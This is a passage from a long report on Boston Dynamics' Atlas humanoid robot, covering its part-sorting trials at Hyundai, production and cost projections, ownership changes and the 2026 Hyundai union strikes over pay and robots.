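An ordinary industrial arm works well when the same part always arrives in the same spot. In sequencing, new containers keep arriving and full carts keep leaving. The parts vary in size, shape and weight, and many sit in dark compartments, some near the floor and some at the top of the container. An arm fixed to the floor can't reach every compartment.

Jackowski chose sequencing because it combines many of the problems that a general-purpose humanoid has to solve anyway. The job also wears people out, because they repeatedly lift, squat and twist with heavy parts such as suspension struts. He accepts that a robot isn't worth having if it often needs help, damages parts or requires painstaking programming for every rare case.

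Sequencing is probably also a forgiving first job. The robot fills the cart before the line needs it, so it can work slowly for a while, and a person can check the cart before it gets there. A robot that installs parts on a moving line has much less time to recover from a mistake, so success at sequencing would be only modest evidence that Atlas can do assembly.

### How Atlas finds a part and its slot

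Boston Dynamics' *Making Atlas see the world* explains how the prototype handled the job with cameras and computer models. The software first looks for the shelving units that hold the parts. It identifies each unit's type and marks the four outer corners of its front and the corners of the compartments inside.

The software already has a model of each type of unit, so it knows how far apart the corners should be. It guesses where the robot is standing relative to the shelves, calculates where each corner would appear in the camera image if the guess were right, and compares that with where the corner does appear. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the total error, which in its usual form is

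Σ ‖observed cornerᵢ − predicted cornerᵢ‖²

When Atlas stands close to a shelf, some of the outer corners fall outside the picture. The many inner corners look alike, so the software could easily mistake one compartment for the next. It uses the outer corners to get a rough position and the inner ones to refine it. Factories also have many identical shelving units, which Atlas tells apart by keeping track of where each one was and how far apart they should be. In a test, an engineer moved a unit while it was out of the robot's view, and Atlas corrected the position and changed its plan.

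Atlas next locates the part itself, which may be shiny metal or dark plastic that barely stands out from its container. The software draws a computer model of the part in a guessed position, compares the drawing with the camera image, and adjusts the guess until the two match. To catch errors, it starts from several slightly different guesses and accepts the result only if they lead to the same answer. Once Atlas is holding the part, sensors in its joints help track it even when a hand blocks the camera's view.

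An error of a couple of centimetres can make a part jam or fall. If Atlas misjudges the angle of its shoulder by one degree, a hand one metre away ends up 1.7 centimetres from where it should be, which is nearly enough to cause this. The engineers therefore calibrate the cameras and joints carefully, and their procedures allow for changes in the robot over time from temperature and repeated knocks. If a part falls, Atlas can look for it on the floor and pick it up.

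The main drawback is that someone has to prepare a computer model of every part. Boston Dynamics had modelled hundreds, but Jackowski expects a complete sequencing system to handle thousands. By August 2025 the company was also training policies that turn camera images directly into movements, so the robot in Georgia may have used either approach or both.

### The roof-rack trial

In October 2025 the prototype practised sorting roof racks for the assembly line without a person steering it, according to The American Bazaar. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026) reports that the trial took place in a parts warehouse at the plant. Boston Dynamics invited the *60 Minutes* team to watch, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, and the programme showed the robot the night before the CES event.

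Jackowski told the programme's correspondent, Bill Whitaker, that this was the first time Atlas had been out of the lab doing real work. The Robot Report says the film showed plant workers watching the robot. Heung-soo Kim, head of global strategy at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics and plans to buy its robots, called the development "very successful" so far. Whitaker thought humanoids were not yet ready for mass deployment.

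Boston Dynamics has not published the robot's speed, its error rate, the number of times a person stepped in or the length of the trial. heise's *Atlas sorts car parts* says Atlas works "largely" without human assistance, while other outlets left out the qualification. The word may mean that engineers occasionally helped, or it may just be cautious writing.

Each missing figure would matter a great deal to a factory. In a plant that makes 1,000 cars in 24 hours, a robot supplying a left and a right roof rack for every car has 43 seconds per rack. If it takes twice as long, the plant needs two robots for the job. If it makes a mistake on one car in 100, somebody has to correct ten cars a day.

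How often the robot needs help determines how much labour it saves. If it needs a minute of help every ten minutes, one person can look after at most ten robots. If it needs a minute of help every two minutes, that person can look after only two, and the plant saves very little labour.

The length of the trial affects how reliable the other figures are. At 43 seconds a rack, a robot would place about 84 racks in an hour. Even if it placed all 84 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, more than ten times the 0.3% that Rodriguez's 99.7% standard allows.

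When Boston Dynamics announced the production model in January 2026, it described Hyundai as a customer "with a completed deployment last year". This presumably refers to the October trial, but "deployment" is a generous word for it. Buyers would normally expect a deployed robot to stay and do the job, and Atlas left after practising it. The trial was still worth doing because it showed that the prototype could sort real parts outside the laboratory, which was new for Atlas.

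### The training centre at the Metaplant

The Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) gives Atlas a more permanent place to practise. It began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on September 22, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). There Atlas learns to prepare materials for the plant's logistics and to sort parts into assembly order, in a space Hyundai designed to resemble a real production site.

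On September 30 Boston Dynamics released a documentary filmed inside the centre and made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studios. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes car bodies, shelves of parts and workbenches laid out as in a factory. Atlas bends at the waist in front of a car, grips a wheel and tyre with both arms and lifts them. It also moves parts from a workbench and works near a second Atlas. A car's wheel and tyre often weigh 20 to 30 kilograms together, so this load could be close to the production model's sustained limit of 30 kilograms and would usually be too heavy for one hand.

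In the film, researchers stand right beside the robot and watch it on monitors. Under the company's safety plan, Atlas would stop working with a person that close, so the researchers were probably following special testing rules. The film shows what the robots practise, but it comes from companies with an interest in the result, and it doesn't show how ready Atlas is to work safely around ordinary staff.

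People still control much of the robots' movement. Boston Dynamics says that trainers at the centre teleoperate Atlas, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), so a trainer may have been steering some of the movements in the film. Teleoperation is a normal part of the training, but a factory would save little labour if it needed one operator for every robot.

The company says Atlas has to gain experience outside the lab. RMAC, a copy of a factory, is a sensible middle step because a robot can drop a part there without delaying a car. Engineers can bring in real shelves and parts, but it is harder to reproduce the disruptions of a real factory, such as a late delivery, a damaged container or a trolley left in the way.

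Hyundai plans to move the centre in 2027 to a new building on the same site with about ten times the space. In August José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, had told investors that the site would grow more than tenfold by the end of 2026, WardsAuto reported. The schedule may have slipped, or he may have meant an earlier stage of the project. Neither Lee nor 凤凰网 gives the centre's current floor area or number of robots, so it is hard to say how much training the new building would allow.

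As of early December 2026, nobody has reported Atlas doing regular production work at the Metaplant or anywhere else. In mid-November, Boston Dynamics was still teaching the robot its tasks at RMAC and checking the results, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). The company's four-legged robot, Spot, does work at the Metaplant, where Hansen saw it helping to look for defects. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas there for sequencing in 2028 and for assembly by 2030.

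### A first trial outside the car industry

On November 17, 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips designed by other companies, would test Atlas in its factories. The tests will start in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). This matches the plan Boston Dynamics announced at CES to add customers in early 2027.

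The GlobalFoundries project is at a much earlier stage than the one in Georgia. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries have to decide which jobs would suit Atlas and what the factories would need to change before they start training it for particular tasks. Boston Dynamics has not disclosed what those tasks might be or how many robots will take part.

The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) notes that chip factories have strict cleanliness and safety rules, and that their equipment and pipes complicate a robot's route. Atlas's IP67 rating covers dust getting into the robot, but the cleanest rooms also require limits on the particles it sheds. The engineers may find it easier to start in the service areas, where Spot already works.

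GlobalFoundries has used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in Vermont for more than four years to read gauges and check the temperature of pumps and motors. Two more Spots began patrolling the space beneath its Singapore factory in April 2026. By November the pair had travelled about 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections, or roughly two kilometres and 200 inspections per robot per day. They completed 99% of their missions successfully.

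Even Spot, a mature robot, fails in one mission out of 100, and its job doesn't require it to handle parts. The figure isn't directly comparable with Rodriguez's 99.7%, because a mission may include many inspections and a missed gauge reading can often wait for the next patrol. GlobalFoundries was satisfied enough to plan to use more Spots in New York, Vermont, Dresden and Singapore. Its interest in Atlas is some evidence of demand outside Hyundai, though a company can agree to a trial without intending to buy.

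Some outlets reported that Atlas was already at work there. The Korea Daily described the robot as "Deployed to Semiconductor Factory" in a headline and testing as "underway" in a photo caption, although the article correctly gave the start date as early 2027. The next day the paper used nearly the same headline above a summary saying that field testing "will begin". The mistake probably arose because Boston Dynamics announced the Atlas trial together with the expansion of Spot. The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) avoided it by naming Spot as the robot the company planned to deploy.

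## Hyundai's plan for 25,000 Atlas robots

GlobalFoundries has agreed only to test Atlas, but Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 of the robots into its own car factories. Hyundai's hopes of building them cheaply depend on that order.

### How the number grew

Hyundai said at an investor event in Boston on May 18, 2026, that it would put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants, according to MDToday's *Hyundai Motor to Deploy 25,000+ Atlas Humanoid Robots, Accelerate In-House Robotics Value*. In 2025 Hyundai had talked about buying tens of thousands of robots from Boston Dynamics, without saying how many would be Atlas. Boston Dynamics used the same phrase when it unveiled the production Atlas in January 2026. "Tens of thousands of robots" could have meant any mix of Atlas, Spot and Stretch.

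In October, Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer of Boston Dynamics, told a conference that Hyundai had committed to about 50,000 robot deployments at Hyundai and Kia sites (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). She was probably counting Spot and Stretch as well, because Hyundai's figure for Atlas was still 25,000 three weeks earlier. "Committed" may also be too strong a word, since a parent company can revise a promise to its own subsidiary more easily than an outside buyer can.

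The plan now runs as follows.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Every Atlas goes to RMAC, the training centre in Georgia, or to Google DeepMind |
| Early 2027 | Additional customers |
| 2028 | Parts sequencing at the Metaplant |
| Second half of 2029 | First robots at Kia's plant in Georgia |
| By 2030 | Parts assembly |

Hyundai doesn't expect Atlas to do regular production work before 2028. The Metaplant can't take many of the 25,000 robots, since it has nearly 1,500 employees and the whole order would be about 17 robots per employee. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* suggests in its summary that all 25,000 could go to American plants, but Lee describes a plan for production lines around the world, which is much more plausible.

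Hyundai is considering its Czech plant as the next site, according to *Will Europe become next proving ground for Hyundai's Atlas robot?* (Byun, 2026). The company also has very large factories in South Korea, where the union opposes the robots.

### Where the robot factory will stand

Boston Dynamics builds Atlas at its headquarters near Boston. Hyundai plans a new American factory that would make 30,000 robots a year, as part of a $26 billion investment in the country. That sum also covers a steel plant in Louisiana and more car production in Georgia, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. None of the published accounts gives the robot factory's share of the $26 billion.

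Reports differ on the factory's location. Axios put it at the Metaplant, while Boston Dynamics' announcement the same day named no site. The Miami Herald later quoted industry officials who thought the Georgia site had advantages for building robots. In September a Hyundai official told Lee only that the group was "planning a new U.S. production facility". Georgia is the most likely location, but Hyundai had not publicly settled on it by then, and nobody has reported that construction has begun.

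The date is uncertain too. Euisun Chung, Hyundai's executive chair, said in an April interview that the group would make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2030 (송, 2026, *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저*). At the investor event a month later, the date was 2028. Both dates could be right if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output, which would be fairly normal for a new plant making a new product.

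Either date requires very fast growth. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that Boston Dynamics was making four Atlas robots a month in the spring of 2026. At that rate it would need about 520 years to fill Hyundai's order. An output of 30,000 a year is 2,500 a month, or 625 times the reported rate. To reach it by the end of 2028, the company would have to double its monthly output roughly every three and a half months, or about every six months to reach it by the end of 2030. A small workshop can double its output quickly at first by hiring people and adding benches, but later doublings need suppliers who can deliver parts by the hundred thousand.

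Hyundai Mobis, which makes the actuators, plans an American plant that can produce 350,000 of them a year from 2028. The Investor reports an industry estimate that each Atlas needs more than ten, and 350,000 would be enough for 30,000 robots if each needed 11 or 12. But the engineers who designed the robot counted about 23, so the plant would make enough for only about 15,000 robots a year. Hyundai Mobis may intend to expand the plant or bring in actuators from elsewhere, but otherwise Hyundai's figures imply that the robot factory will run at half its capacity.

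### Ten months of work

At full capacity, the factory would build 25,000 robots in ten months (25,000 ÷ 30,000 × 12). Even if all of McMaster's 50,000 were Atlas robots, building them would take only 20 months.

The factory could make 30,000 robots a year, while 25,000 is the total that Lee says Hyundai will reach "over the next few years". Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, misreads the plan by treating the 25,000 robots for Hyundai and Kia as part of a single batch of 30,000, with 5,000 left to sell. If Hyundai took its robots evenly over five years, it would need 5,000 a year. The factory would then have to sell the other 25,000 made each year to outside customers, or make far fewer.

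A slow start is more likely. In 2028 Hyundai will use Atlas at one plant for one kind of job, and the second plant won't get any of the robots until late 2029. Outside demand could grow faster. Lee reports that Boston Dynamics is talking to companies in aerospace, food and drink, logistics and the life sciences, among others. Those companies already use Spot or Stretch, so the sales staff have contacts there. But customers who know that Hyundai is still testing Atlas on its own line will probably wait for the results before ordering thousands.

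An underused factory would be expensive, since the building and machinery cost the same however many robots it makes. Hyundai could avoid this by building the plant in stages. It still has good reason to announce the full size, because parts suppliers quote lower prices to customers who expect to buy in bulk. McMaster made a related point when she said that Hyundai's order gave her company "planning certainty".

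### Could an Atlas pay for itself in two years?

Atlas still had no official price in October, according to Pearl. The Investor reports an industry estimate that each robot will cost $130,000 to $140,000 to build in early mass production. In January, Boston Dynamics said that most customers should see a return within two years, according to The Decoder. Carscoops combines the low end of the build estimate with this two-year return, reporting that Atlas costs $130,000 and that Hyundai expects to earn this back within two years.

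An outside buyer would presumably pay more than the robot costs to make. Spot, a much simpler machine, sells for about $100,000 and for up to $300,000 with extra equipment, McMaster said. Still, $130,000 is a reasonable figure for Hyundai's own factories, and the sum is easy to do:

yearly saving = labour cost per hour × hours worked × speed compared with a person

payback in years = price ÷ (yearly saving − yearly upkeep)

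Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour including benefits, and the robot works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days, or 4,000 hours a year. If it works half as fast as a person, it saves $30 × 4,000 × 0.5 = $60,000 a year. At a price of $130,000, it pays for itself in 130,000 ÷ 60,000 = 2.2 years, before upkeep. The next table varies the speed and adds annual upkeep of 10% or 20% of the price. The speeds and upkeep rates are guesses, because no Atlas has worked long enough for anyone to know them.

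| Speed compared with a person | No upkeep | $13,000 a year | $26,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4.3 years | 7.6 years | 32.5 years |
| Half | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| Three-quarters | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| The same | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

With $13,000 of upkeep, Atlas would have to work at 65% of a person's speed to meet the two-year payback claim. Boston Dynamics has not published how fast the robot sorted roof racks in Georgia, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table applies. Savings depend as much on hours as on speed. In a plant with a single shift, a half-speed robot would save only $30,000 a year, the same as a quarter-speed robot on two shifts. A third shift would cut the half-speed robot's payback to 1.7 years with the lower upkeep.

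Paying people to help the robots could easily cost more than repairing them. If one person looks after ten robots, each robot's share of that person's time costs $12,000 a year on the same assumptions. If one person can look after only two, the share is $60,000, which cancels the whole saving from a half-speed robot, so the robot never recovers its purchase price.

The table also leaves out the cost of preparing a factory and training the robot for each job, and it assumes that the robot lasts long enough to pay for itself. If payback takes 2.8 years, a buyer whose robot wears out in two will lose money. The calculation also excludes any savings from preventing injuries, which would shorten the payback, although part of Hyundai's case for Atlas is that it will take over heavy and repetitive lifting. A two-year payback looks possible for a fairly quick robot that rarely needs help, but Boston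 Dynamics has not yet shown that Atlas meets both conditions.

### Getting the cost down to $30,000

A slow robot could still be worth buying if it were cheap. At $30,000, with upkeep at a tenth of the price, an Atlas working at half speed would pay for itself in about six months, and one working at quarter speed in just over a year.

The industry estimates put the production cost at $30,000 once Boston Dynamics has built 50,000 robots. Manufacturing costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If the thousandth Atlas costs $135,000, the middle of the range, the cost would have to fall by about 23% with each doubling to reach $30,000 by the 50,000th. The cost of solar panels, a famous success, has fallen by about 20% per doubling, so the forecast is optimistic but not absurd. On the same curve, the 25,000th robot would still cost about $39,000, so Hyundai's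 own order of 25,000 would not be enough to bring the cost down to $30,000.

Most of the saving has to come from the actuators. McMaster put them at roughly 70% of the cost of an Atlas's parts, and The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gives 60% of the total manufacturing cost. If 23 actuators account for 70% of the cost of a $130,000 robot, each costs about $4,000. In a $30,000 robot with the same proportions, each could cost only about $900.

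McMaster said Hyundai Mobis will supply the actuators at cost. This lowers the price Boston Dynamics pays but doesn't make the actuators cheaper for the group to produce. The $30,000 forecast still depends on savings in materials, machining and assembly.

### SoftBank sells its last shares

SoftBank's 2020 agreement with Hyundai gave it the right to make Hyundai buy its remaining 9.65% of Boston Dynamics if the company had not listed in the United States. That right was due to expire on July 20. Hyundai announced on July 16 that SoftBank had exercised it, according to Nam's (2026) *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*.

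Hyundai did not disclose the price of SoftBank's last stake in Boston Dynamics. Korean media put it at about 500 billion won, or $335 million at the time. *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) had given a similar figure in June. By September, exchange-rate changes had raised the value of 500 billion won to about $370 million. Carscoops mistakenly printed the price as "500 million won", but its dollar figure was correct.

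Another report, *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (Lee, 2026), supports the higher number. It puts Chung's planned spending on the purchase at 120 billion won. The shareholders were to divide SoftBank's shares in proportion to their existing holdings. Chung would get a quarter of the shares, so the whole stake would cost about 480 billion won.

Hyundai's "full ownership" of Boston Dynamics would include a 25% stake owned by Chung, the group's chair. HMG Global, a joint investment company of Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis, would hold 62.5%, and the group's logistics company, Hyundai Glovis, would hold 12.5%. Chung therefore has a large personal stake in the company that makes the robots his group is ordering, which is one more reason to be cautious about treating the order as evidence of demand.

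If 9.65% was worth 500 billion won, the whole company was worth about 5.2 trillion won, or $3.5 billion. That is roughly three times the $1.1 billion valuation in Hyundai's 2021 deal, but far below the market estimate of 30 trillion won that Lee reported that week. At 30 trillion won, SoftBank's shares would have been worth 2.9 trillion won, nearly six times what it reportedly got. The old agreement may have fixed the price, but SoftBank did not have to sell. Either it wanted the money very soon or it doubted that anyone would pay the higher price in the near future.

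### A share listing, some day

Shares in Hyundai Motor more than doubled after the company unveiled the production Atlas at CES, then lost much of that gain as news about its robots became scarce, according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*. By mid-September the shares were up 25% for the year, compared with 60% for the wider Korean market.

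Many investors hope that Hyundai will list Boston Dynamics on Nasdaq. An unnamed senior executive at the group said in September that a listing in 2027 "won't be easy". Song points out that this is not a delay, because Hyundai has never set a date. Lee had reported that the market expected a listing in about 2028. An analyst at Meritz Securities thought 2029 or 2030 more likely, because Hyundai has to collect data from working robots and improve them before it can sell many to other companies.

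Boston Dynamics lost 528 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025, three times its revenue for that year. Its losses since 2021 total about 1.7 trillion won. As long as the company is private, the Hyundai companies and Chung have to cover its losses.

The optimistic valuations depend on the robot plan working. IBK Securities valued Boston Dynamics at 141 trillion won in 2030, expecting it to sell 65,000 Atlas, Stretch and Spot robots that year for almost 11 trillion won (about $8 billion), more than 60 times its 2025 revenue. That is about $124,000 per robot, so the forecast depends on selling prices staying high even as production costs fall. If rivals cut their prices, customers will expect Boston Dynamics to do the same.

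Kim Hyun-su, a fund manager at IBK Asset Management in Seoul, said it might take "far more time" for humanoids to replace people on an assembly line. He thought it was easy enough to make robots dance and much harder to have them carry heavy loads in a factory.

### New leaders and the alliance with Nvidia

Boston Dynamics had no permanent chief executive for most of this period. Robert Playter, who had presented the production Atlas as the company's best robot ever, retired in February 2026, weeks after CES. *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026) reports that the chief operating officer, the chief strategy officer, researchers and senior engineers left after him. According to the same report, as quoted by Gizmodo, the company was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai faster.

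McMaster ran the company from February to October. She reorganised all of it about two weeks after taking over, and said it had been "very slow" to reorganise. Rohit Prasad became chief executive on October 7, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Prasad had been a senior vice president at Amazon and head scientist for its voice assistant, Alexa. Pearl notes that his experience is mainly in AI, though much of it was with software for a physical product.

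The choice suggests that the owners consider the robot's intelligence the harder remaining problem. They may be right, given how well Atlas already moves. But the plan for 2028 also requires knowing how to raise production from four robots a month to thousands, and Hyundai will probably have to supply that knowledge itself. In October it set up a team called RX, short for "Robotics Everything", to oversee its robot strategy worldwide (Tsai, 2026, *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production*).

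Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, is another partner, and the production Atlas uses its chips. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Chung in Seoul, and the two companies announced a wider plan to turn their research on robots and other AI-controlled machines into industrial products. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plans include a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in South Korea.

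A few weeks after the report of four Atlas robots a month, Huang said that the partners were getting "very very close" to industrialising robotics. His company sells the chips that such robots need, so his optimism is not strong evidence. The alliance should help with training and computing, but it does much less for the supply of motors, gears and hands, which account for most of the cost and most of the production problem.

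### Earlier dates

Some of Hyundai's few earlier promises about Atlas can be checked. When Boston Dynamics introduced the electric prototype in April 2024, it said Hyundai would test uses for it over the next few years, and the first trial in a Hyundai plant came 18 months later. At CES, Hyundai promised to open the training centre in 2026, and it did, though the centre's expansion may be running late. The GlobalFoundries tests are due in early 2027, which is when Boston Dynamics plans to add customers.

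The longest wait has been for a share listing in the United States, which the 2020 agreement allowed for. SoftBank gave up waiting after more than five years.

This is a decent record for opening a site and arranging trials with a handful of robots. It is little evidence of whether Hyundai can make thousands of humanoids on time, because the group has never tried. Investors hoped to learn more at Hyundai Motor's annual strategy presentation on August 26, 2026, but the company only confirmed that Atlas would start at the Metaplant in 2028, according to *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인* (김, 2026). The next day, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities cut the target price for Hyundai's shares, citing the lack of detail about robots, according to *현대차 로보틱스 신사업 구체화 부재에 목표주가 하향* (고, 2026).

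## The labour dispute at Hyundai in South Korea

Investors liked the production Atlas much more than Hyundai's Korean factory workers did. The workers' union, the Hyundai branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, has about 40,000 members. On January 22, 2026, seventeen days after the CES event, it declared that "not a single robot" could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Atlas had helped make Hyundai the third most valuable company on the Korean stock market, and the union said it didn't know "whether to laugh or cry" about this, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). Hyundai had set no date for bringing Atlas to its Korean plants, and still had none when the strikes began in July.

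The union wanted a formal say over the robots rather than a permanent ban, according to *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), an account of the dispute on the Chinese business site Huxiu. After President Lee Jae Myung remarked that a world with such robots was coming anyway, the Metal Workers' Union replied that it had asked for negotiations because jobs were at stake and that critics were wrongly painting it as Luddite, The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'* reports. Lee Sang-heon, a director at the International Labour Organization, called the Hyundai union's stance a "typical bargaining tactic" and urged workers to retrain, according to People Matters' *Hyundai’s humanoids plan sparks union protests*. He was probably right about the tactic, but the workers may also have been worried about the robots.

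### From the warning to the settlement

The annual wage talks opened on May 6. On June 12, at the eleventh session, the union declared that the talks had broken down (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations*). Union members voted on whether to strike on June 24.

Reports of that vote give two figures for strike support, and both are probably right. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members backed a strike, while *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) gives 92%. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Approves Strike Vote... Countdown to Securing Right to Strike* reports that 37,348 of the 39,668 eligible members voted, so 92% of the votes cast would be just under 87% of the whole membership. The next day a state mediation committee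 suspended its work on the dispute, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

On July 8 Hyundai and the union agreed to study a change in how the company pays its workers, but the union decided the same day to strike. From July 13 to 15 each shift stopped work two hours early. More partial strikes followed, and by August 12 the stoppages had grown to four hours a shift. On August 21 the union held its first full eight-hour strike in ten years, at the Ulsan, Jeonju and Asan plants. A union official expected about 3,000 people, including members of other unions, at a rally outside Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul.

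Negotiators met again on August 24, talked through the night and reached a tentative deal early the next morning. Members approved it on August 31 with 61.55% of the vote (19,183 of 31,166 ballots). Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 8,472 members didn't vote, so only about 48% of the membership voted for the deal.

The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) attributes the abstentions to a loss of faith in the union, whose leaders the site strongly opposes. That may be part of the reason, but voting for a strike strengthens the union's negotiators even if nobody walks out, so strike votes often get more support than the compromises that follow.

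### How far was this a strike about robots?

The union had finalised its demands on April 16 (The Asia Business Daily, *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union*, 2026). Most of them concerned money. The table compares them with the terms of the August deal, which come mainly from The Investor and from Lee's *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (2026).

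| Issue | The union's demand | The August deal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more (about $72) |
| Performance pay | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | 800% of monthly base pay, up from 750% | Put off to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement age | 65, up from 60 | 65 if the law changes |
| AI and robots | Guaranteed jobs and working conditions | Shared information, talks about jobs and 500 hires |
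| Fixed monthly salary | Pay that doesn't depend on hours worked | Not among the published terms |

Some coverage presented the dispute as a fight over Atlas. *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (Semafor, 2026) reported that The Wall Street Journal had described the July strike as the global car industry's first stoppage to address humanoids, and added that the sides were also deadlocked over pay. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the union struck because it opposed putting Atlas on the production line.

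*Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) lists robots and AI among the key issues that held up an agreement. Hyundai resisted a new demand for job guarantees. At the eighth round of talks, the company replied that existing laws already gave workers enough protection and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment, according to Herald Economy's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*.

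Still, the strike was mainly about pay and retirement. On the day of the full strike, union spokesman Kim Jin-wook said the two sides still disagreed over the retirement age and bonuses, Hyunjoo Jin of Reuters reported. Herald Economy's list of the main disputes does not include robots. The union had also held partial strikes in 2025, before Hyundai announced any dates for Atlas. Its demand for a share of the profits gained force in 2026 because Samsung and SK Hynix had just paid their chip workers very large bonuses, according to Business Today's *Hyundai Motor Workers Strike Over Bonuses, Robot Job Security* (2026).

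The settlement also suggests that robots were not the main reason for the strike. Lee's comparison of Hyundai's last two offers shows that the improvements were small sums of money, such as another 2,000 won a month in base pay and another 500,000 won in the lump sum. The sides also settled new hiring and old damages claims, but the union signed without getting the control over robots that it had demanded in January. If robots had been its main reason for striking, it would probably have held out for more concessions on them.

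### What the strikes cost

Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in total. Because both the day and night shifts stopped work, the production lines were idle for about 120 hours.

The most common estimate is 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.67 billion) in lost sales. Jin credits it to the Yonhap news agency, but Yonhap's report, carried by The Korea Times as *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), cites unnamed industry sources. CBT News, an American trade outlet, gives more than 2 trillion won and also cites industry estimates. Lee gives the lowest figure, more than 1 trillion won. A summary above Lee's article attributes it to Hyundai, but the article itself doesn't say who made the estimate.

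The higher estimate fits the length of the strikes better. It works out to 460 vehicles for each hour the lines were stopped, at about 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle, which is plausible for Hyundai. At the same price, 1 trillion won would cover only about 24,000 vehicles, or 200 an hour. The lower figure may be an early count or a very loose minimum.

None of these figures measures lost profit. Hyundai didn't have to buy parts for cars it didn't build or pay workers for the hours they were on strike, and it can make some of those cars later.

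### The robot terms

Hyundai and the union agreed that robots and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) are essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. They also agreed to share information openly about new businesses and technologies and to manage the change in manufacturing together, according to Hyundai's account in The Investor. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that the two sides will discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers for its Korean plants, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.

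In January the union had insisted that no robot could enter Hyundai's plants without its agreement. Under the reported terms of the deal, Hyundai only has to tell the union about plans to bring in robots and discuss what would happen to the workers. If the talks failed, nothing in those terms would stop the company from going ahead. The union could threaten another strike, but it could have done that without the deal.

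The union also did not get a guarantee of jobs. The 500 hires are the firmest of the robot terms because they come with a definite number and dates, and Lee presents them as a response to fears of job losses. But they equal only about 1.25% of the union's membership. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. At that average rate, the company would cut 500 jobs in about six months.

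Management may have gained more from the robot terms than the union did. The union began the year by saying that Atlas was unwelcome "no matter the circumstances", but by August it had accepted in principle that Hyundai needs robots. The remaining argument is about how Hyundai introduces them and what the workers get in return. The promise to share information has some value in that argument, because if the union learns of a plan a year early, it can bargain over it before Hyundai has spent the money.

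### The deal at Kia

The union at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, similarly demanded compulsory consultation on new technology and complete job guarantees, according to Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026). The union reached a tentative deal on August 25, the same day as the Hyundai union and one day before a planned strike.

Of the Kia union members who voted, 64.1% approved the deal, and the company settled wages without a strike for the sixth year in a row. The terms reported in The Korea Times' *Kia union approves wage deal, marking 6th straight year without strike* (2026) are nearly the same as Hyundai's on pay and include nothing on robots. Kia also plans to use Atlas, but the first robots are due at its plant in Georgia, not in South Korea. The union's willingness to settle on pay also suggests that robots weren't yet important enough to keep either group of workers from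 settling.

### The workers' case

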